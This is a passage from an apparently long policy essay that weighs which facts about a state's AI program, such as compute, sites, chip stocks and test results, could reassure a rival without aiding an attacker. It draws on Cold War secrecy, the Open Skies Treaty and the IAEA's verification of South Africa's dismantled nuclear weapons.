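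### How a reassuring fact can invite an attack

In the rule used earlier, a rival attacks if q × s × L is greater than c, where q is the estimated threat, s is an attack's chance of success, L is the feared loss and c is the rival's cost of attacking. In the earlier examples, disclosure changed q and s but not c. Soviet disclosure would also have lowered c, because much of that cost was the retaliation that Americans expected. Some invented numbers show the effect, with L again at 100.

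| What the weaker state does | q | s | q × s × L | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its weakness secret | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 40 | Peace |
| Reveals its weakness | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 6 | Attack |
| Opens up after building a force that can retaliate | 0.2 | 0.7 | 14 | 40 | Peace |

Revealing weakness lowers the rival's estimate of the threat from 30 percent to 10 percent, but it also shows the rival that there are few targets and that little would survive to retaliate. With s at 0.9 and c at 6, the rival would refrain from attacking only if its estimate fell below about 7 percent. Photographs probably would not lower it that far, though a believable promise of good behavior might.

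Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that exaggerates its strength to deter an attack makes its program look more threatening. Suppose the state in the first row exaggerated so successfully that the rival's estimate of the threat rose to 90 percent. The rival's expected loss from leaving the state alone would then be 45, which is more than its loss from attacking, so it would attack.

### The missile bluff

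Khrushchev took that risk. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched the first satellite. In November he told an American interviewer that his country had "outstripped" the United States and possessed the absolute weapon. In January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet that the country was several years ahead in mass-producing ICBMs.

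Around this time Khrushchev also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei, an engineer in the Soviet rocket industry, asked how he could say so when the country had no more than half a dozen intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev laughed and said the number didn't matter, since he was not planning to start a war. It was enough for the Americans to think he could hit back hard.

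Khrushchev did the same with weapons that existed only on paper. His son Sergei's design bureau had been working for just a few months on a "global missile", which would wait in orbit with a nuclear warhead, when Khrushchev told journalists that the Soviet Union would soon have it. When Sergei complained that he was giving away a secret, Khrushchev answered that no sane government would put a warhead into orbit, and that the missile was a propaganda weapon.

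The claims convinced many Americans. In a study five days after the speech of January 1960, Gallagher and Southard took the "rapid growth" of Soviet intercontinental missile forces as their starting point. They judged Khrushchev's intentions more accurately than his strength. They concluded that he was not claiming a decisive advantage and that he thought both sides were strong enough to deter each other. His bluff had worked if that was the impression he wanted to give.

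Sergei also credits it with ending the Suez crisis of 1956, when his father threatened Britain and France over their attack on Egypt. That claim is doubtful, because American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more.

### What the Soviet Union paid for secrecy

A rival that cannot count a state's weapons has to guess, and American guesses were often too high. In July 1955, the month of the Geneva summit, foreign observers at an air show outside Moscow saw what looked like more than two dozen new long-range bombers. By a widely repeated account, a smaller group had circled back and flown past again. American intelligence soon forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of heavy bombers by the end of the decade, and in 1956 Congress voted extra money for American bombers. The Soviet Union built only a fraction of the predicted number. As fear of this "bomber gap" faded, fear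 of a "missile gap" replaced it. Two candidates for president in 1960, Senator Stuart Symington and the eventual winner, John F. Kennedy, claimed that the United States was falling behind in missiles.

Refusing Open Skies also failed to stop American overflights. American military aircraft had been flying secretly over Soviet territory since early 1954, Haight reports, and Eisenhower had approved money for the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, eight months before the Geneva summit. After the Soviet refusal, he relied on secret flights, though he knew how provocative they were. The Air Force sent balloons with cameras across the Soviet bloc and claimed they were for weather research. The U-2 began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Soviet radar detected it from the start, but Soviet defenses could not shoot one down for almost four years.

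The secret flights gave the Soviet Union the disadvantages of inspection without the benefits. The Americans learned where its bases were, but Soviet officials had no say over the routes, saw none of the pictures and got no flights over the United States in return. The U-2 photographs did reassure Eisenhower. They strengthened his belief that there was no missile gap and helped him resist calls for a huge increase in military spending. But he could not publish them without admitting to the flights, so the public went on believing in the gap.

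The flights also damaged relations. In February 1960 Eisenhower told his intelligence advisers that his one asset at a summit was his reputation for honesty, and that losing a plane during talks could ruin it. On May 1 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, and the Paris summit planned for that month collapsed. In August the United States recovered its first photographs from a reconnaissance satellite, under a secret program called CORONA.

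By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25. Sergei Khrushchev puts the true number at six. On October 21, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric ended the Soviet bluff about missile strength in a public speech. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver in a first strike.

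By then Kennedy had sped up the production of American missiles. Soviet boasting had made this easier to justify, but it was not the only cause. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the buildup went ahead anyway. Sergei blames the American military and its suppliers, who benefited from talk of a gap. He recounts a walk at Camp David in 1959 on which Eisenhower told his father that American generals got money out of him by warning of new Soviet weapons. Even if the story is true, the bluff still hurt the Soviet Union by giving those generals their best argument. The Soviet Union did not deploy large numbers of comparable light missiles until 1967, about five years after the United States, so for most of the 1960s it faced a much stronger rival than it might otherwise have.

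The events of 1961 also tested Khrushchev's fear that the United States would attack if it knew how weak the Soviet Union was. It now knew, and it did not attack, although officials considered how it might. In September, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen helped to draft a plan for a small surprise strike on Soviet long-range nuclear forces, to be available if the crisis turned into a general war. Such a plan could be considered only because satellites had shown how few targets there were. Kennedy never ordered the strike, and even a nearly perfect one would have left the Soviet Union with weapons that could devastate Western Europe.

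Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the shortage of missiles at home that Gilpatric had made public. Khrushchev's son says his father wanted only to protect Cuba from an American invasion. If the historians are right, exposing a weaker state's bluff led it to take a far greater risk.

### When a weaker state can afford to open up

Sergei's account suggests that his father objected to openness only while the Soviet Union was weak. When Kennedy suggested a joint flight to the Moon in 1961, Khrushchev did not reply, because he thought cooperation would show the Americans how few missiles he had. Kennedy repeated the offer in 1963. By then the Soviet Union had several dozen intercontinental missiles, which Khrushchev thought were enough to deter an attack. He now thought everyone would benefit if the Americans knew about them, and satellites were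 revealing the country's secrets in any case.

A weaker state may therefore do better to disclose late, once it has a force that would survive an attack. But a rival that sees that force being built may strike before it is ready. The Soviet Union got through its own buildup with secrecy and bluff, and was lucky to face presidents who did not want a war.

A state could also answer its rival's most urgent question without revealing its own overall strength. The Soviet proposal of May 1955 did something like this. Observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields would have noticed an army gathering for an attack, but they would not have learned how many bombers or bombs the country had. However, the proposal offered little protection against the attack that the United States feared most. Americans objected that a nuclear strike could come before any such movement of troops.

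The Soviet case for secrecy depended on the fact that the weapons the Americans feared also protected the Soviet Union. Evidence that there were few of them would have made the country look both less threatening and easier to attack. An AI program is different if the state has other means of defending itself. A nuclear-armed government that shows its AI program is small may reveal targets, but it gives its rival less to fear and can still retaliate with nuclear weapons if attacked. Khrushchev's reasoning applies much better to a state without nuclear weapons that relies on its reputation in AI to deter attacks, perhaps because it might retaliate with cyberattacks.

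### Krasnoyarsk and the Open Skies Treaty

By the 1980s the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads that could reach the United States, and Mikhail Gorbachev, its last leader, had much less to lose from openness. A dispute over a radar gave him a chance to try it. In 1983 American satellites had found a huge radar under construction deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. A 1972 treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the Reagan administration called it a violation.

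In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress walk around the radar site near Krasnoyarsk and photograph it. The radar was half-built, and the visitors doubted that it could guide a missile defense, which was the most alarming American suspicion. The Reagan administration still called it a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it had broken the treaty. The visit had shown that the danger was smaller than some Americans feared, even though the official Soviet explanation was false. The admission was embarrassing but no longer dangerous, because the United States was not going to attack a nuclear superpower over a radar.

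President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, this time for all the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance. Twenty-four countries signed the Open Skies Treaty on March 24, 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up. It took effect in 2002. *Open Skies*, a 1996 briefing by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the treaty was to work. Each country would accept a yearly quota of flights by unarmed aircraft with cameras, radar and, later, infrared sensors. The treaty limited how much detail the sensors could pick up, and any signatory could obtain the pictures.

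The treaty did not remove the old worry that flights would reveal more than intended. FAS warned that a skilled analyst could learn commercial secrets from a factory's layout, power sources, ventilation and cooling ponds. Countries had to give 72 hours' notice before flying over the United States, and the US Defense Department set up a system to alert sites along the route so they could cover sensitive equipment or move it indoors. The advance notice helped protect secrets, but it also gave a dishonest host time to hide things. This was tolerable because the treaty was meant to build general confidence, and no government had to rely on a single flight to decide whether to go to war.

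This milder form of openness did not last either. The United States announced in May 2020 that it was leaving the treaty, and left in November. It accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and along part of the Georgian border. It also said that Russia appeared to be using the pictures to help target American and European infrastructure with precision weapons, much the same charge Soviet officials had made against the US Air Force in 1955. Russia asked the remaining members, many of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of its territory to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. Both countries still had satellites, so the collapse probably hurt them less than it hurt smaller members that had none.

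## Which facts about an AI program can be shown, and what each gives away

At Geneva in 1955, Eisenhower told Zhukov that a country could hide atomic bombs from inspectors but not airfields. Similarly, a state can easily hide an AI model's weights but not the large data center used to train it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The weights of a model trained there would fit on storage drives that one person could carry.

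The table rates twelve kinds of fact that a government might release to calm a rival. The ratings are judgments, made on the assumption that the program is less dangerous than the rival fears and that the rival believes the disclosure. A competitor wants to copy the program and an attacker wants to stop it, though one government may want both.

| Fact | How much it reassures | Help to a competitor | Help to an attacker |
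|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Some, because it limits what the program can train and how soon | Little | Little |
| Site locations | Little | Little | A lot for unknown sites, little for known ones |
| Power use | Little | Little | Little for a yearly total, a lot for details of the supply |
| Chip stocks | Some, because they include chips not yet in use | Some | Some, because they show how fast the program could rebuild |
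| Size and date of training runs | A lot if the state announces them in advance | Some | A lot before and during a run, little afterward |
| Test results | Some, if they cover the strongest model | Some | Little |
| Stated purpose | Almost none | None | None |
| Safety and shutdown rules | Some for a rival that fears accidents, little for one that fears domination | Little | Little for the rules, a lot for the mechanism |
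| Military contracts | Little, and they may alarm | Little | Some |
| Algorithms | Some | A lot | Little |
| Model weights | Some, because the rival can run the model too | A lot | Some |
| Security arrangements | Little | Little | A lot |

Military contracts rate poorly because publishing a list of them can confirm a rival's fear and may give the rival a reason to attack, as Iran's explanation for targeting Amazon's data hub in Bahrain suggests. An empty list would be more reassuring, but the rival would need proof that nothing had been left out.

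### What outsiders can already see

Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, permits and satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, a modern AI data center, unlike a warehouse, has large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate how much heat each can remove, and work out how much power the computers inside could draw. They then estimate the number of chips from what they know of the owner's purchases.

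Epoch estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. It expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates can also be badly wrong. One put a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

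Epoch AI's database of data centers has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3 Epoch estimated the share at 46 percent, though it could be between 30 and 79 percent.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from the campus's cooling equipment that four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Vapor above a cooling tower and colored blurs left by turning fans showed which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a figure of 170 megawatts, because one of the four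 buildings had not yet opened and about a quarter of the racks in the area are reportedly empty.

The next table compares Horinger with SpaceX's site in Memphis, using figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The last row is an illustrative calculation that assumes every chip works on the same training run at 35 percent of its theoretical peak.

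| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Chips | About 113,000 Huawei Ascend | About 440,000 Nvidia |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Time for a training run of 10²⁶ operations | 21 days | 1.5 days |

Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its compute, because Huawei's chips do much less computation per watt. A rival that judged the site by its power use alone would overestimate its compute by a factor of about two and a half. Showing power use is therefore less reassuring than showing compute.

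The figures are uncertain. Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the estimate fell from 89,000 to 81,000 on November 6. Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000, which would make Horinger 5.5 percent as large. But even the top of Horinger's range is less than 13 percent of the lower figure for Colossus 2.

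American officials would therefore learn little from a Chinese announcement that Horinger is comparatively small. Suppose a rival thinks a large program has a 55 percent chance of becoming a grave threat and a small one has a 5 percent chance. If it considers both sizes equally likely, its overall estimate is 30 percent, and proof that the program is small lowers this to 5 percent. If satellite images have already made it 90 percent sure that the program is small, its estimate is only 10 percent, and the same proof lowers it by just five points. Confirming a fact that a rival can already see does the state little harm, but it also adds little reassurance.

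### What they still cannot see

A state can tell outsiders more where their estimates disagree. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant does not file the kind of annual report required of American public companies, and several large landlords have never gone public. The paper's own count of more than 1,000 facilities, for AI and other uses, totals over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

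Official Chinese figures don't show how much AI compute China has. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025, but the target counts 32-bit arithmetic, while Epoch rates AI chips by 8-bit arithmetic. Outsiders can also estimate compute from chip production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Neither figure includes the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, which come to about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews that cites the South China Morning Post. Rivals would therefore learn more from a full Chinese statement of compute than from a similar American one.

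Boasts can make a program look more threatening than it is. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a site using the full gigawatt would need about 660,000 Huawei chips, nearly three quarters of all the Ascend 910C chips that Epoch estimates Huawei had sold by the end of March. But Z.ai may use other makers' chips, and a building can be ready for a gigawatt long before it contains the chips to use it. The report could therefore be true even if the program is still modest, but a frightened rival might not realize that.

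Epoch often can't tell who uses a data center, and its database may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Visits help a little. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a tour of a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts, so at least one Chinese operator already lets foreign analysts in. But visitors mostly see buildings and machines. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without better information about the chips.

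### What laws and companies already disclose

Some of the best evidence about American AI programs comes from disclosures required by laws unrelated to AI. SpaceX listed Colossus 2's chips and power in a filing for its share offering. Local permits for backup generators often give a site's address and owner, and sometimes its plans. They also describe part of the power supply, which could help an attacker. As in 1955, the United States is already much more open than the other country, before either side offers to disclose anything.

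Newer laws deal with AI directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, the European Union's duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and China's interim rules on generative AI in August 2023.

| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The largest developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model | Safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | Models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer |
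| European Union | A summary of each model's training data | Notice of models above 10²⁵ operations, and on request their training compute, time and energy use | Systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes |
| China | Lists of registered services | Security assessments and details of algorithms | Models that nobody offers to the public in mainland China |

These laws protect consumers and the public, and a foreign government gets only what officials publish. California lets companies black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The laws also leave gaps around military systems and unreleased models, where a rival is most suspicious. California's summaries cover internal use, but they go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests.

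Companies vary in how much they publish about their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no figures for the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety. The following year, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time. Most leading developers publish test results with a new model, including tests of whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. A rival can learn a good deal from these reports about models it can already buy access to.

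### Why scale is a poor guide to capability

A large data center doesn't necessarily contain the best AI. AI Frontiers argues that compute, chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress toward superintelligence, and that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter as much. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and prepare to sabotage a project that was only a national cloud service, or it might miss a new kind of model that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had used much less infrastructure than American developers had.

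Compute still sets a limit, so showing it reassures somewhat. On the assumptions in the earlier table, Horinger would need almost seven months for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. But if better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same result, the run would take less than three and a half months, and no satellite image would show the change. A compute figure that was accurate a year ago could also be too low by a factor of more than three, because the compute of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

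Test results measure capability more directly, but a rival has to know which model they describe. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If that becomes normal, rivals will learn little about how far a program has advanced, even from truthful reports on every public model. They would also need to know that the testers tried hard, since a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe.

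AI Frontiers predicts that states will spread false information understating their progress to avoid sabotage, so a rival may doubt even a truthful report of slow progress. Spying is a difficult substitute for disclosure because an agent who can see how far a program has got may also be able to steal its methods. Both sides therefore have some reason to prefer disclosures that show progress without revealing algorithms. Establishing a program's progress is hardest near a sudden breakthrough, when a rival may have only days or weeks to learn of it and decide what to do.

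### Hard cases

With advance notice of training runs, a rival would know when to expect a more powerful model, and it could learn to trust the notices if later evidence matched them. But an attacker would also learn when interference would do the most harm. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so an attack that spared those copies and the chips might destroy only a few days of work. A state could reduce the danger by announcing the size and month of a run without naming the site. Reporting a run afterward is safer, but too late for a rival that fears that run will produce a decisive strategic advantage.

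A chip inventory is more informative than a count of working data centers, because a state could install stored chips quickly. The inventory also shows how well the program could recover from an attack. A state with 100,000 chips in use and 60,000 in storage could replace more than half of the chips in use, while one with only 5,000 in storage would reveal that the damage would last. Competitors would also learn which chips the state can't get enough of, which would help a government tighten export controls.

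A rival that fears a loss of control will want to know who can stop a training run and how fast. A state can usually publish that rule safely, but not how a halt order travels through the system, because an attacker might forge one, which would cost much less than a missile strike. A general description of security may likewise reassure a government that worries about terrorists stealing a model, and California requires the largest developers to publish one covering how they protect unreleased weights. A list of guards, locks and network defenses would mainly help someone get past them.

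Unlike the other disclosures, publishing algorithms or weights reduces the loss that the rival fears (L in the rule used earlier), because the rival can use the same technology and is less likely to fall far behind. Chinese companies already release the weights of some of their strongest models, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Outsiders can test these models themselves instead of relying on the developer's report.

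Releasing the weights gives away a great deal, though. A competitor gets the product of an expensive training run for free, and the developer can never take the weights back. An attacker can also search the model for weaknesses in systems that depend on it. The release reassures a rival only about that model, so if the developer keeps a stronger one, the loss the rival fears may hardly change.

### Why purpose is harder to show than scale

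A program's size limits what it can do this year, whatever its leaders want, but they can change its purpose. Horinger could run a chatbot for ordinary customers one day and begin a training run for the army the next, using the same chips, cooling and power supply. Even a complete record of its past civilian work would not show what its leaders would order next.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two measures to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others, and applies them to 24 weapon technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

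| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Few obstacles to agreement, as with long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections, as with warships and tanks |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear plants | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons, drones and satellites from 1970 |

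The exception in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Limits on missiles became easier to verify because the missiles' design and deployment changed. In 1962 American intelligence found that the Soviet space program and military used the same boosters and launch sites, so a freeze on missiles would have required inspections of both. By 1971 military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and used well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change did more to make the arms agreements of the 1970s possible than better satellites, which Coe and Vaynman had credited. Both probably mattered, since the Americans needed satellites to see the silos.

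Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and American negotiators struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could expose American military secrets.

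In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's civilian nuclear reactors. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack. Reassurance through transparency worked in this case partly because inspecting a reactor reveals very little about tanks or aircraft.

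Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because the signs of military use may lie deep in a system's code, and the same code may be valuable to companies and armies throughout the country. This explains well why purpose is hard to show, but it is a weaker argument against disclosing scale, since a large AI data center is fairly easy to recognize and an outsider can estimate its compute without reading any code. Their evidence is also indirect. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors, and AI is often one of these. They also studied arms control agreements, while a state trying to prevent an attack may only need to make its rival somewhat less afraid.

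### Marking military AI apart

In their later chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose deliberately making military AI look different. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require AI in weapons to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, or keep checkable records of its reasoning. Members would supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules, much as nuclear exporters require safeguards from their customers. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to important markets.

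Separating military from civilian AI systems could make civilian data centers safer to inspect, since they would hold fewer military secrets. Watermarks identifying military systems would also make a growing military program easier to observe. But they would show an attacker which sites mattered to the armed forces. A state that wanted to cheat could also leave its most important military system unmarked, so the lack of a watermark can't show that a system is civilian.

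The proposal also works better for drones and missiles than for easing a rival's fear of a decisive strategic advantage. That fear is about a general model, which might be entirely civilian until its government asked for military uses. Vaynman and Volpe assume that breakthroughs will remain fairly visible, because private companies lead the work and have commercial reasons to publicize it. The reports of powerful internal models make that assumption doubtful. If it is wrong, a rival could watch every marked weapon and still miss the system it feared most.

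## How South Africa and later states tried to prove that they hid nothing

A state that declares its dangerous systems still has to persuade its rival that it has declared all of them. Nuclear inspectors, who have long dealt with this problem, call a declaration correct if everything on the state's list is really there, and complete if the state has left nothing off the list. They check correctness by visiting the listed places and measuring what they find. To check completeness the same way, they would have to visit every other place in the country, which is impossible.

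Suppose a country has made 700 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium and declares 600. Inspectors could weigh every ingot on the list and find the declaration correct. To discover the missing 100 kilograms, they would have to work out how much the country could have made.

In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history collected by PNNL, an American government laboratory, former IAEA officials recall debating whether "correctness" already implied "completeness". They decided that it didn't, and after Iraq they also felt that checking correctness was no longer enough. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspections should cover both, according to the US Department of Energy (2021).

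### South Africa's secret bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its government decided to build them in 1974, when it was increasingly isolated because of apartheid and feared Soviet influence in the region. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, describes a strategy of disclosing the weapons to get outside help. In the first phase, which the government never went beyond, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would tell the United States or another power in confidence. If nobody stepped in, it would consider announcing the weapons or testing one underground.

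By November 1989 South Africa had six finished bombs and the uranium core of a seventh. The bombs were the simplest kind, in which a gun fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope such bombs need, and a pilot plant near Pretoria had raised that share to 80 percent or more.

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to destroy the bombs. A ceasefire in Angola, an agreement to withdraw 50,000 Cuban troops and the end of the Cold War had removed the threat the bombs were meant to deter.

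| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26, 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling of all the bombs |
| July 10, 1991 | South Africa joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
| September 6, 1991 | The last of the bomb uranium returns to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| September 16, 1991 | South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA takes effect |
| October 30, 1991 | South Africa declares its nuclear material and sites |
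| September 1992 | The IAEA reports no evidence that the declaration is incomplete |
| March 24, 1993 | De Klerk discloses the former weapons program |
| September 1993 | The IAEA reports on the former weapons program |

### A declaration that left out the past

NPT members without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The treaty applies only from the day a state joins. In 1991, South Africa had to list the nuclear material it owned, but not what it had used the material for, so it declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium and did not mention bombs. Its main weapons plant, the Circle, stood about 15 kilometers from the country's nuclear research center. Armscor, the state arms company, had removed all traces of uranium from the plant before the inspection agreement took effect, so South Africa did not have to list it. The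 government reportedly feared that admitting to the bombs then would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

The IAEA's members asked it to check that the declaration was complete, and in 1992 its inspectors visited two places that were not on South Africa's list. One was Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert, where they found a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor. Officials told them that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. South Africa had drilled shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for nuclear tests that it never carried out. Stumpf later revealed that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts, so the building the inspectors visited probably covered a test shaft.

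Officials described the other place, Building 5000 at the research center, as an abandoned laboratory for reactor research. Early work on the bombs probably took place there, according to *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran 1994).

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "no evidence" that South Africa had left any site or material out of its declaration, or that it had conducted a nuclear test at Vastrap. As far as anyone knows, both findings were accurate. South Africa had declared everything the treaty required but still concealed what other governments most wanted to know.

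The amount of uranium strongly suggested a weapons program. One inspector told PNNL that nobody would make so much just to fuel a research reactor, and that the agency would have had to raise the matter itself if South Africa had not admitted to the program.

### De Klerk's disclosure

On March 24, 1993, President F.W. de Klerk told a joint session of parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and destroyed them (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). He complained that some governments had lost faith in the IAEA after Iraq and were hurting South Africa's nuclear exports by accusing it of hiding enriched uranium. He said that "South Africa's hands are clean" and offered inspectors full access to the program's former sites and their records, although the treaty did not require it.

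CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the day after his admission, judged that press reports and scrutiny at home and abroad had probably forced him to make it, but that he appeared to be acting in good faith. The analysts did not expect the admission alone to end the controversy. They thought he wanted to settle the matter before sharing power with the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid movement. Some of the people who most needed reassurance were inside the country. The analysts noted that many Black South Africans might still fear that whites would use nuclear weapons against them in a race war.

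### Counting the uranium

The main question was whether South Africa had kept back some bomb material. All the uranium entering an enrichment plant must end up as enriched product, depleted waste (known as tails), or losses. In principle, inspectors could measure what went in and what remained as waste to calculate how much enriched uranium there should be.

Cochran's figures show why this didn't settle the matter. Each kilogram of uranium fed into the pilot plant contained 7.11 grams of U-235, and each kilogram of tails still contained about 4.56 grams, so the plant had moved roughly 2.55 grams into enriched uranium for every kilogram of tails. The plant produced 370,643 kilograms of tails. The operators had thought the tails almost worthless and had measured them badly, so the average of 4.56 grams could easily be 0.71 grams too high or too low.

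| U-235 left in each kilogram of tails | U-235 that must have gone into enriched uranium |
|---|---|
| 3.85 grams | 1,208 kilograms |
| 4.56 grams | 945 kilograms |
| 5.27 grams | 682 kilograms |

Some of this went into reactor fuel or was tied up in starting the plant. Allowing for that, Cochran calculates that the weapons-usable uranium should have contained about 752 kilograms of U-235. South Africa's own margin of error was 526 kilograms either way. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so the margin was enough for about 21 bombs.

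South African officials said the gap between the calculated and declared amounts was less than a fifth of the margin. Cochran infers from this that 88 to 105 kilograms appeared to be missing. By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for about four bombs, but inaccurate measurements alone could explain the gap.

The inspectors therefore estimated instead how much the plant could have produced. Safeguards rules required South Africa to keep its records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. These records showed when the plant had run, how much electricity it had used since 1980, and how long it had stood idle after an accident in 1979. Scientists who had worked at the plant explained its unusual chemical losses. The inspectors also had the FBI and other countries' agencies test samples of the records, and all found that the ink and paper were as old as they should be.

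The inspector who made the estimate reconstructed 15 years of operations with a hand calculator. He told PNNL that he learned how much South Africa had declared only after giving his own figure. He therefore could not have adjusted his assumptions to reach the declared amount, which makes the match between the two figures much stronger evidence.

By September 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had made 22 trips to South Africa and more than 150 inspections of individual sites. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium one plant could have made was consistent with South Africa's declaration. The agency had not yet resolved a discrepancy at a second plant, which made fuel for power stations.

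Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspectorate, suggests that the 1991 declaration was incomplete. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, he attributes the match to weapons uranium that South Africa had not previously reported. The agency's report from the time contradicts this, as its auditors found that all the uranium from the bombs was already back with the Atomic Energy Corporation, and open to inspection, when the agreement took effect.

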